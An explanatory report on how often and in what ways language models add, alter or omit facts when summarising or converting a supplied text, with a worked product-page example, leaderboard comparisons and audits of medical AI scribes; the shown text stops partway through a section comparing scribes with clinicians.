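# Hallucination when language models summarise, reformat or convert text

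## What is a hallucination when the model has the source text?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text using patterns it has learned from a large collection of documents. People often ask it questions, which it answers from what it learned. They also give it a report to summarise, notes to lay out more cleanly or a web page to turn into a database record. The input then contains every fact the model needs, but the model still sometimes adds, alters or omits a fact.

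Researchers call the added and altered facts *hallucinations*. Here, the *source* is the text or data that the user supplies for summarising, reformatting or converting, and a hallucination is content in the output that the source does not support. Common usage is broader. For example, *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) applies the word to content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated, whether or not there is a source to check it against. The word has changed meaning more than once. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to computer vision, where it had a more positive sense and covered techniques such as adding detail to a low-resolution image. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) starts with machine translation, where the word referred to translations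 unrelated to the original sentence, and follows its use through summarisation until it covered falsehood in general.

### How a model writes from a source

A model produces its output one *token* at a time, a token being a piece of text that is often only part of a word or number. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually a likely one. That token then joins the input for the next step. The probability of a whole output of n tokens is the product of the steps, where the vertical bar means "given":

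P(output | source) = P(t₁ | source) × P(t₂ | source, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | source, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The model calculates each token's probability from the input and from its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers already set by training, so its output depends on both the source text and regularities in the training documents. Suppose a product page lists a price of £34.99 and an old price of £49.99. Once the model has written "£", the page makes "34" very likely, but the model also gives some probability to "49" and to the openings of other prices that are common for such products. The procedure doesn't label tokens as copied or invented. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made a related point about the summarisers of their day in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Those systems were trained to assign high probability to each word of a reference summary, and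 a sentence could be quite probable by that measure while being inconsistent with the document.

### Faithfulness, factuality and the types of error

*Faithfulness* is agreement with the source, even if the source is wrong, and *factuality* is agreement with the world, even if the fact isn't in the source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and a question about where the Games took place according to the document. The faithful answer is "Mars", although "Paris" is factual. In conversion work, the faithful answer is normally the right one. An archivist who digitises old records, for example, needs their mistakes preserved, perhaps with a flag, because silently correcting them destroys evidence.

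This report uses Ji and colleagues' definitions of two kinds of faithfulness error. An *intrinsic error* contradicts the source. For example, an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary gives 2021. An *extrinsic error* adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine in a summary of an article that never mentions China. The same definitions apply to structured data. If a database entry lists the Pickwick Hotel with a moderate price range, describing its prices as "high" is an intrinsic error, and adding that it is "in San Diego" is an extrinsic one.

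An extrinsic error may happen to be true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a more recent survey, makes the same point. Ji and colleagues grant that a true addition can make a text more informative, but they report that most researchers treat such additions with caution, since a reader who has only the source cannot check them.

An *omission* is source content that the task required but the output lacks. It is not a hallucination because it adds nothing unsupported to the output, so a record with half its fields missing can still have a hallucination count of zero.

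All these definitions assume agreement about which source decides what is true. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, the user asks where he lives, and the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Researchers who study summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while those who study general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues therefore ask anyone who uses the word to specify what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. Each claim in the output can then be judged true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

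Their worked example is a news article about a company whose revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The summary gives the correct revenue but falsely states that the company exceeded expectations and that its chief executive praised a strong performance. These two false claims make the summary a hallucination.

When a model summarises or converts a text, the source is the reference, the model sees all of it, and the source overrides outside knowledge. An extrinsic error is often "unknown" rather than "false", however, and Liu and colleagues do not automatically treat unknown claims as hallucinations. In their summarisation example, they partly address this by assuming that the article is a complete description of events, which gives grounds for rejecting a detail that it lacks. This report uses a stricter definition that counts any unsupported content as hallucination,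 whether or not the source contradicts it.

Papers classify hallucinations differently, which matters when comparing their results. Bang and colleagues reserve "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. They call everything inconsistent with the input "intrinsic", including statements that the input merely fails to support. They would therefore call an invented detail in a summary intrinsic, whereas Ji and colleagues would call it extrinsic. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) instead distinguishes factuality hallucination from faithfulness hallucination, which includes departures from a supplied text.

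### The study behind the distinction

Maynez and colleagues at Google introduced the terms intrinsic and extrinsic to summarisation research. They sampled 500 BBC articles and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from automatic systems and one from the journalist who wrote the article. Three trained annotators compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article and marked any words that the article did not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article counted as supported. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators marked at least one word in it.

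By this test, 73.1% to 79.3% of summaries contained a hallucination, depending on the system, as did 76.9% of the journalists' own sentences. The journalists had written these sentences to introduce their articles, and often included facts that the article did not repeat. The systems had trained on thousands of articles paired with such introductions, so the "correct" summary regularly contained material missing from its source. Intrinsic errors, which contradict or distort the source, appeared in 16.9% to 19.9% of system summaries but only 7.4% of the journalists'.

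The annotators then used Wikipedia and Google Search to check whether the unfaithful summaries were at least true. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, and even for the best system, true but unfaithful summaries made up only 7.8% of the total. These figures come from small, older systems trained on one unusual dataset, so they can't be used to estimate the error rates of current models.

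One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system called him "Nigel Goldsmith", although the name Nigel appears nowhere in the article. Another system wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office, but it does not support the claim that he had held it. Maynez and colleagues sorted errors by where the material came from, so they classed the first error as extrinsic and the second as intrinsic. Ji and colleagues sort errors by whether the output contradicts the source. The two tests usually agree, but the Khan error looks extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition, because the article does not establish whether he had ever been mayor.

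The journalist's summary of the same article and one system's summary both dated the election to 2016. The article gives no year, but the date is correct. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions if they improve the summary and are true given background knowledge, though they noted that the field had no consensus on this, and it still has none.

### One page, one record, one sentence

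A small example shows the errors side by side. HTML is the language of web pages. Its standard, maintained by the group WHATWG, describes a page as a tree of elements and text. Tags mark the elements, and attributes hold details such as the address of a link. JSON is a text format for structured data, built from pairs of names and values. A value can be a string, a number, true, false, null, a list or another set of pairs (Bray, 2017, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*).

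Here is an invented shop page, reduced to its essentials:

```html
<h1>Tarnbeck Kwikboil Kettle</h1>
<p>Now £34.99 (was £49.99)</p>
<ul>
  <li>Capacity: 1.7 litres</li>
  <li>Usually dispatched in 3 to 5 days</li>
</ul>
```

The user asks for a record with seven fields, and specifies null for anything that the page does not give. A correct answer is:

```json
{
  "name": "Tarnbeck Kwikboil Kettle",
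  "price_gbp": 34.99,
  "previous_price_gbp": 49.99,
  "capacity_litres": 1.7,
  "dispatch": "Usually 3 to 5 days",
  "weight_kg": null,
  "manual_link": null
}
```

A correct one-sentence summary would be "The 1.7-litre Tarnbeck Kwikboil Kettle costs £34.99, down from £49.99, and is usually dispatched in 3 to 5 days."

Now a faulty record:

```json
{
  "name": "Tarnbeck Quickboil Kettle",
  "price_gbp": 49.99,
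  "previous_price_gbp": 49.99,
  "dispatch": "Usually 3 days",
  "weight_kg": 1.2,
  "manual_link": "/manuals/quickboil.pdf"
}
```

And a faulty summary: "The 1.7-litre Tarnbeck Kwikboil Kettle costs £34.99, down from £49.99, and is dispatched in 3 to 5 days."

| Faulty output | On the page | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Price of £49.99 | £34.99 now, £49.99 before | Intrinsic: old price taken as current |
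| Weight of 1.2 kg | No weight | Extrinsic: invented value |
| "Usually 3 days" | Usually 3 to 5 days | Intrinsic: range cut to one number |
| No capacity field | 1.7 litres | Omission: dropped field |
| "Quickboil" | "Kwikboil" | Intrinsic: silently "corrected" name |
| Link to a manual | No link | Extrinsic: invented link |
| "is dispatched" (summary) | "Usually dispatched" | Lost qualification: an omission that leaves an unsupported claim |

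Several of these errors would survive a casual check. The figure 49.99 is on the page, so a search would find it, but the record assigns it the wrong role. The weight is plausible for a kettle and might be right, but nothing on the page confirms it, so the record would be unfaithful even if it were factual. "Quickboil" looks like an improvement, but a search for it in the stock list would find no match. The summary omits one adverb and so presents an estimate as a promise.

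The faulty record is also valid JSON. TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax* defines only the syntax and leaves the meaning of the content to those who produce and receive it. A program that reads the record will therefore accept the wrong price as readily as the right one. For the same reason, the user had to specify what null stands for. A schema, the machine-readable description of the fields an output must have, can itself lead a model to invent a value if there is no way to mark one as missing.

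A *hallucination rate* is the share of outputs, sentences or fields with unsupported content, and it means little until its unit is known. The rate for this record is 100% if the unit is the record, and a single wrong field would have given the same result. It is 83% if the unit is the field, because five of the six values are unsupported. The missing capacity affects neither figure.

### From copying to summarising

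These definitions are harder to apply when the task leaves the model more freedom. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) sorts answers that cite sources into categories that also fit summaries and conversions well. A quoted answer reproduces claims word for word. A paraphrased answer conveys the same information as its source, so that each implies the other. An entailed answer conveys no more than the source but may leave things out, and an abstractive answer may add claims. As answers became more abstractive, people took up to three times as long to verify the cited information.

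Exact copying is the strictest task because it has only one correct output, and a character-by-character comparison finds every departure from it. On the kettle page, "Quickboil" differs from the source at its first letter, so it is an error whether or not the change was reasonable.

Reformatting can change the layout, for example by turning bullets into a table or reordering fields, but the output must contain the same information as the source, so additions and omissions are both errors. Checking reformatted text takes a little more care than checking a copy, because the checker has to ignore differences in layout.

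In extraction, the model picks named values out of a source and places them in a fixed structure. The user wants only some of the content, often in another form. Writing "£34.99" as the number 34.99 is faithful as long as the field name includes the currency. Choosing between two prices requires some understanding of the page. A schema can also be too narrow for its source. If the user had asked for a minimum and a maximum number of days, there would have been no field for the word "usually". Even so, each field contains a small, definite claim that can generally be checked against the page.

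Summarising leaves the most choices to the model, which has to select, compress and rephrase. If the kettle summary included "30% off", that figure would not be on the page, but it could be calculated from the two prices. "Enough for about seven cups" follows only if a cup holds roughly a quarter of a litre, which the page does not state. "An electric kettle" is a likely guess that most readers would not notice, but the page would fit a stovetop kettle just as well.

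Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) defined terms for such cases in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. They compare a sentence with the document alone and, separately, with the document plus knowledge of the world. Both comparisons allow knowledge of the language.

- A sentence is *explicitly supported* if it follows from the document and each event, relation or state in it has an equivalent there.
- It is *implicitly supported* if it follows from the document without such a direct match, as the 30% discount does.
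- It is *contradicting* if the document implies that it is false.
- It is *out-dependent* if it does not follow from the document alone but does follow once outside knowledge is added. The seven cups belong here.
- It is *fabricated* if it does not contradict the document and even outside knowledge fails to support it. The electric kettle falls here, unless a reliable source confirms it.

A further label, *ambiguous*, covers sentences whose verdict depends on how they are read. One summary stated that a factory had moved because of "pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move.

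Their main example of outside knowledge comes from golf. An article says that Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986, and a summary credits him with six victories in the Masters Tournament. A reader who knows that the jacket is the winner's prize would label this a paraphrase, while a reader who knows nothing of golf would label it unsupported, though both have read the article correctly. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) has a "benign" label for additions that readers find acceptable, but acceptability also depends on the reader.

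Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by a range of models. About 74% were faithful, most of them explicitly supported, and 15% were fabricated or contradicted the source. Another 9% were "out-dependent", meaning they relied on true background knowledge that was not in the document. The share of unfaithful sentences is therefore 15% if such knowledge is acceptable and about 24% if everything must come from the document.

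## How often do models add or change facts when they summarise?

The most widely quoted figures on summarising come from Vectara, a company that has ranked language models by their hallucination rates since 2023. Vectara counts whole summaries, whereas Ding and colleagues counted sentences. Two other leaderboards, FaithJudge and FACTS Grounding, test a similar ability with different documents and judges. For models in use in 2025, published rates run from under 1% to more than 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, for example, had a hallucination rate of 0.8% on one set of articles and 35% on another.

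### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara gives every model the same articles and the same prompt. It then uses a detector it built, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), to score each summary against its article on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is their share of all summaries.

Vectara's current prompt requires the model to keep the tone of the passage, write no more than a fifth of its length, and rely on the passage alone: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." A model may decline if the text is unreadable or has too little content to summarise, and Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate. It also publishes each model's answer rate, because a model could otherwise look more faithful by refusing the difficult articles.

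The original set held about 1,000 articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. Most were short, with a median of 217 words, and a quarter had about 42 words or fewer, according to Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents and a model answers from them.) By 2025 the leading models all had rates close to zero. Vectara's *hallucination-leaderboard* for 29 April 2025 gave o3-mini-high a rate of 0.8%, or about eight summaries in 1,000. With so few errors, chance alone can move a rate by half a percentage point in either direction, so the test could hardly distinguish between the best models.

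In late 2025 Vectara replaced the set with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. They cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance, and Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex. Its example of an easy text is a first-person news feature about panic attacks. Its hard example, from the manual of an electronic device, explains which groups of pins set the boot order, the data bus width and the network mode, so swapping two numbers can make a summary wrong.

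The new rates were much higher. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest at launch, 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM came close behind. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Two OpenAI models allow only a rough before-and-after comparison. The rate was 0.8% for o3-mini-high on the old articles and over 10% for the later GPT-5 on the new ones.

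Harder articles only partly explain the difference between Vectara's old and new rates. At the same time, Vectara revised the prompt and switched from the open version of HHEM to the commercial one, so the old and new rates are not directly comparable.

The company also has an interest in the result, because it sells the commercial detector and a hallucination corrector, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering both to customers. It keeps the articles private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from rescoring the summaries. According to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a profile of the project by the software agency DEV.co, the leaderboard was still active in May 2026, when it covered more than 100 models and used version 2.3 of HHEM.

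### From claims to summaries

Because Vectara counts whole summaries, its rate depends on how many claims a summary makes as well as on how reliable each claim is. If each of n claims has the same independent chance p of being wrong, then:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten claims and a 1% chance of error in each, the result is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, so 9.6% of summaries contain an error. Other values show how quickly the rate grows:

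| Chance that a claim is wrong | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 3% | 14.1% | 26.3% | 45.6% |

The same calculation can convert an error rate per summary into an error rate per claim. If every summary made ten claims, Flash-Lite's 3.3% would correspond to about one wrong claim in 300, and Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% to about one in 70. A reader who cannot tell which claims are wrong would still have to check them all.

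Real errors are not independent. A model that confuses two people in an article may attribute several statements to the wrong one. When errors cluster like this, the same number of wrong claims affects fewer summaries. If 1% of claims are wrong, 100 summaries with ten claims each contain ten wrong claims on average. If those wrong claims always came in pairs, only five summaries would be affected.

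Ding and colleagues' figure of 15% also makes the problem look milder than it is, because it is the share of sentences that are unfaithful, not the share of summaries that contain an error. Their summaries averaged about five sentences. If unfaithful sentences occurred independently, about 56% of summaries would contain at least one.

### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues, most of them at Vectara, built FaithJudge because existing detectors, including HHEM, often disagreed with human readers. FaithJudge is a general language model that is given the errors people marked in other summaries of an article before it judges a new summary of that article, so it can only test models on articles whose summaries people have already annotated.

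The leaderboard uses 72 articles from FaithBench and 150 from RAGTruth, another collection of model outputs in which people marked the hallucinations. It also includes 139 question-answering tasks and 150 tasks in which the model describes a business from JSON data. The headline rate combines all 511 responses. Here are the results for seven of the 12 models in the paper, with the summarising tasks shown separately:

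| Model | FaithBench summaries with a hallucination | RAGTruth summaries with a hallucination | Rate over all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 18 of 72 (25%) | 14 of 150 (9%) | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21 of 72 (29%) | 10 of 150 (7%) | 10.2% |
| o3-mini-high | 25 of 72 (35%) | 12 of 150 (8%) | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 29 of 72 (40%) | 15 of 150 (10%) | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 of 72 (39%) | 22 of 150 (15%) | 16.1% |
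| Llama 4 Maverick | 37 of 72 (51%) | 20 of 150 (13%) | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 of 72 (44%) | 19 of 150 (13%) | 28.4% |

The overall failure rate can mislead readers interested only in summaries. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, has by far the worst overall rate because it failed on 77 of the 150 business descriptions. It failed on 51 of the 222 summaries, and the much larger Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 50.

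Both sets of articles are harder than an ordinary sample. Bao and colleagues chose the FaithBench articles because detectors gave conflicting results on summaries of them, and Tamber and colleagues dropped any RAGTruth source for which none of the earlier models had hallucinated. The FaithBench articles come from Vectara's original set, so they allow a rough check on o3-mini-high's 0.8% score there. FaithJudge flagged 25 of the model's summaries of 72 of those articles as faulty. Even if every other summary in the set of about 1,000 had been perfect, the error rate would be 2.5%. The two tests used separately generated summaries, but the choice of hard articles is unlikely to explain the whole gap. HHEM probably passed summaries that FaithJudge would have failed.

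A later list, on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), also gives hallucination rates over all four tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest rate at 6.26%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.65% and DeepSeek's R1-0528 at 9.78%. GPT-4.1 has a rate of 11.94% and Qwen2.5-72B 20.74%.

### FACTS Grounding

Each example in FACTS Grounding contains a document and a user's request, and the model must write a long answer using only information from the document. The score is the percentage of answers that pass. The original version, which Google DeepMind (2024) released with 1,719 examples, also required enough detail to satisfy the request. A vague answer could fail without containing a false statement, so subtracting the score from 100 does not give a hallucination rate.

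The current version is part of Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), published in December 2025. It has new judge models and averages the results on a public and a private set of examples. Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, holds the private set and runs the tests. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report results for 15 models, with 95% confidence intervals of about two points for most of them:

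| Model | FACTS Grounding v2 score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 61.8% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

The best score in December 2024 was 83.6%, but the judges have changed since then, so the lower scores in the new table do not show that models became less faithful. Newer models do not always score higher within the new table, and GPT-5.1 is almost 20 points below GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro scores five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro at staying within a document, though it leads the FACTS suite overall because it is much better at recalling facts and searching the web. Google, like Vectara, has a stake in its own leaderboard, and its models hold three of the top four places in this part.

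### Why the rankings disagree

Gemini 3 Pro missed Vectara's top 25 but is within the margin of error of second place on FACTS Grounding. The two tests reward different behaviour. Vectara asks for a short summary and gives no credit for covering the important points. As Tamber and colleagues acknowledge, a model that copied passages from the article would technically avoid hallucination. Such an answer would fail under the original FACTS rules if it did not address the request. Terse, cautious models therefore have an advantage on Vectara's test, while models that explain things fully have more to gain on FACTS.

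Measured hallucination rates depend on which model acts as the judge. Tamber and colleagues ran FaithJudge with three language models as judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 of o3-mini-high's 511 responses as hallucinated (6%), while Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94 (18%). The ranking of the three models they tested varied less. Llama 4 Maverick came last under every judge, including itself, and the other two changed places once. These leaderboards are therefore better evidence of how models rank than of how often they hallucinate.

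Even the ranking of models is uncertain. Tamber and colleagues compared rankings of ten models with one based on human labels. Of the 45 possible pairs, Vectara's old leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order from the human ranking, and FaithJudge reversed six. FaithJudge had an advantage because it worked on the articles that people had labelled, and its input included their notes on the other summaries. The human ranking also changed depending on whether it counted clear errors, doubtful cases or harmless additions.

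Sample size limits the comparison further. With 511 responses, a rate near 10% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, which covers the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash in the FaithJudge table. Vectara's larger set reduces the margin to about 0.7 points. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for a detector that consistently misjudges one kind of writing.

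### Do reasoning models summarise less faithfully?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps them with mathematics and programming. On Vectara's new set, several of the best-known reasoning models had hallucination rates above 10%, while a small, fast model had the lowest rate. Vectara had already reported that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3. On the new set, R1's rate was again above 10%, while the rate for the later DeepSeek-V3.2 was close to the lowest.

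These results come from different products, which vary in size, training and writing style as well as in whether they reason. A better experiment would give one model the same articles with reasoning on and off. Without that, at least three other explanations need checking.

One possible explanation for the difference is summary length. A model that makes twice as many claims will have nearly twice the hallucination rate, even if each claim is just as reliable. For length alone to explain the difference between Flash-Lite's 3.3% and Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6%, Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would need more than four times as many claims. Both models had the same length limit, so length probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though it could account for smaller gaps. Vectara records the average length of each model's summaries but does not adjust the rates for it.

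Another possible explanation is that reasoning models add more true background knowledge. Vectara's prompt forbids this, so these additions count as errors, but many readers would not mind them. The evidence on their share of errors is mixed. In Tamber and colleagues' tally of the 750 FaithBench summaries, 396 had an unwanted hallucination as their most serious fault and only 84 had nothing worse than a benign addition, so removing the benign cases would leave most of the errors. Ding and colleagues found a larger share, more than a third of the unsupported sentences. True additions might explain part of the gap, but neither study compared reasoning models with others, so the size of that part is unknown.

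The detector may also be at fault. On four collections of human-labelled summaries, the open version of HHEM had a balanced accuracy of 53% to 77%, where guessing would give 50%. Vectara's new leaderboard uses the commercial version, but any detector distorts the rates it reports. If it catches a share s of the faulty summaries and wrongly flags a share f of the faithful ones, then:

reported rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

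Suppose, for illustration, that the detector catches 60% of summaries with hallucinations (s) and wrongly flags 3% of faithful ones (f). A model with a true hallucination rate of 1% would then have a reported rate of 3.6%, mostly from false alarms, and one with a true rate of 20% would have a reported rate of 14.4%. The models would still be ranked correctly, but the ranking could change if f varied between them. For instance, if the detector wrongly flagged free paraphrase more often than sentences close to the original, a reasoning model that rephrased more would look less faithful than it was.

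The other leaderboards provide a partial check, because they use different judges. On FaithJudge's later list, the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1-0528 rank above GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. Among OpenAI's reasoning models on FACTS Grounding, GPT-5 scores 24 points above GPT-4.1, but o3 and o4-mini score well below it. On Vectara's own table, o3-mini-high was near the top when the articles were short. These mixed results suggest that particular reasoning models do badly on long, difficult articles when HHEM is the judge, rather than that reasoning in itself makes summaries less faithful.

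### Source length, summary length and position

Vectara sorted its new articles into ten groups by length and found that hallucination rates tended to rise with length. Rates were also consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones. The trend with length does not establish that length is the cause, because long articles may also differ in subject and difficulty.

Another complication is that the prompt limits a summary to a fifth of the article's length, which allows 100 words for a 500-word article and 2,000 for a 10,000-word one. If models use even part of the extra allowance, summaries of longer articles contain more claims, and the rate rises for that reason alone. Separating the effect of article length from that of summary length would require fixed-length summaries of sources of different lengths, ideally the same article with and without extra material. Vectara's length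 groups also cannot show whether errors are concentrated in one part of an article. Testing that would require moving the same fact between the beginning, middle and end of a document.

Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, found that simple constraints on the output, such as a length limit, reduced unfaithfulness by up to 30% without any retraining. They tested models with prompts designed to provoke errors, including in Arabic summarisation, and used a jury of other models to judge the answers. Shorter summaries could produce a reduction of this size just by making fewer claims, even if each claim were no more reliable. For example, if each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, cutting a summary from ten claims to seven lowers the share of summaries with at least one error from 9.6% to 6.8%, a fall of 29%, but the reader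 gets three fewer facts.

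## What goes wrong in summaries of medical notes, research papers and news?

A leaderboard counts a wrong date and a wrong drug dose as one failure each. People who check summaries against their sources by hand can also judge what harm an error might cause. Much of this checking has been done in medicine, where doctors have begun to use *AI scribes*, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note.

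### Medical notes

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. The lowest figure matches the per-sentence rate that Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations, using 25 transcripts in each of 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

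The doctors checked each sentence of the note against the transcript for hallucinations, and each sentence of the transcript against the note for clinically relevant omissions. They marked an error as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
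| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The headline percentages for omissions and hallucinations have different denominators, so comparing them understates how much more common omissions were. Counted per note, omissions outnumbered hallucinations nine to one. Asgari and colleagues correctly stress that an individual hallucination was more likely to be major than an individual omission, but there were still more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

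Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations of clinically relevant information. Asgari and colleagues found these the most worrying because a later reader cannot tell which version is right. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause nobody had mentioned. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section, which often contains instructions for colleagues or the patient.

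The averages also combine setups with widely different results. One setup produced a single major hallucination in 25 notes and another produced 25. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which was choosing prompts for its own clinical product.

Doctors have since rated AI scribes in ordinary use. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of them. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the rated notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real remarks recorded wrongly or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One of these notes included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which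 was not the plan, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

Hallucinations were again more likely than omissions to be serious (9 of 41, against 7 of 64). But the physicians were judging from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so the figures exclude anything the note left out that the physician had also forgotten.

A more deliberate search finds more omissions. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software proposed the ten most likely omissions in each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians reviewed them independently. Both confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. At least one clinician accepted 141 of the 250 candidates, but both accepted only 71. Whether a reader counts something as an omission depends heavily on what they think the summary was for.

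### One note in three

In *One note in three*, the most detailed audit of commercial products, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three scribes and collected 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for errors and proposed 13,678, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of these, with a third model breaking ties. The 618 findings that survived, some of them duplicates, came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. Leaving out invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have got right, lowers the rate to 24.8%.

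The examples show how specific the errors can be:

- A patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the recording was inaudible. The note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.
- A clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The note gave 500 mg up to four times a day, half the dose.
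- An ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, still had to be booked. The note recorded it as done that day.
- During a telephone call, a clinician remarked that they would normally examine the patient at this point and could not. The note had a physical-examination section describing the rash.
- A patient's name was inaudible, and the note called them "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

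In several of these errors, the scribes made up plausible details that a clinical note is expected to include, such as a name, an allergy status or examination findings, when the consultation hadn't supplied them. The invented kettle weight in the first section is the same kind of error, though it matters less.

Other errors may have started before the summarising. In one note Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The names sound alike and the scribe was working from audio, so speech recognition may have caused the mistake. The scribe that received written transcripts had at least one verified failure in 21.3% of its notes, compared with 40.4% and 42.3% for the two that received audio. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products on these figures, and the scribes differ in other ways. Still, anyone using such rates to judge how well a language model summarises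 should allow for speech-recognition errors.

The strictness of the reviewer matters even more. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed about a fifth of the notes with a lenient instruction instead of the strict one, the share of proposed errors that passed review rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure, depending on the standard.

A physician on the team checked a small sample of the findings and upheld 20 of 21, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. They also reviewed 13 possible errors that the models had considered important but rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. Either the strict standard excluded many real errors or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags, and these samples don't show which.

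Studies also appear to disagree about omissions because they count them in different units. Omissions made up 23.1% of Fox and colleagues' findings but 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits by human reviewers. The share of notes with omissions is much closer, at 15.4% for Fox and colleagues and 18% for Taylor and colleagues.

### Do doctors make fewer errors?

Comparisons of notes by AI scribes and clinicians conflict. In UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five simulated visits. Thirty raters, who did not know who had written each note, scored the human notes higher in all five cases, and the scribes' notes were consistently weaker on accuracy and thoroughness. The raters' form grades overall quality and does not count errors. Fox and colleagues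 cite an earlier study in which two ratings of the same emergency-department notes, made with the original version of that form, had a correlation of only 0.07, so small differences in score mean little.

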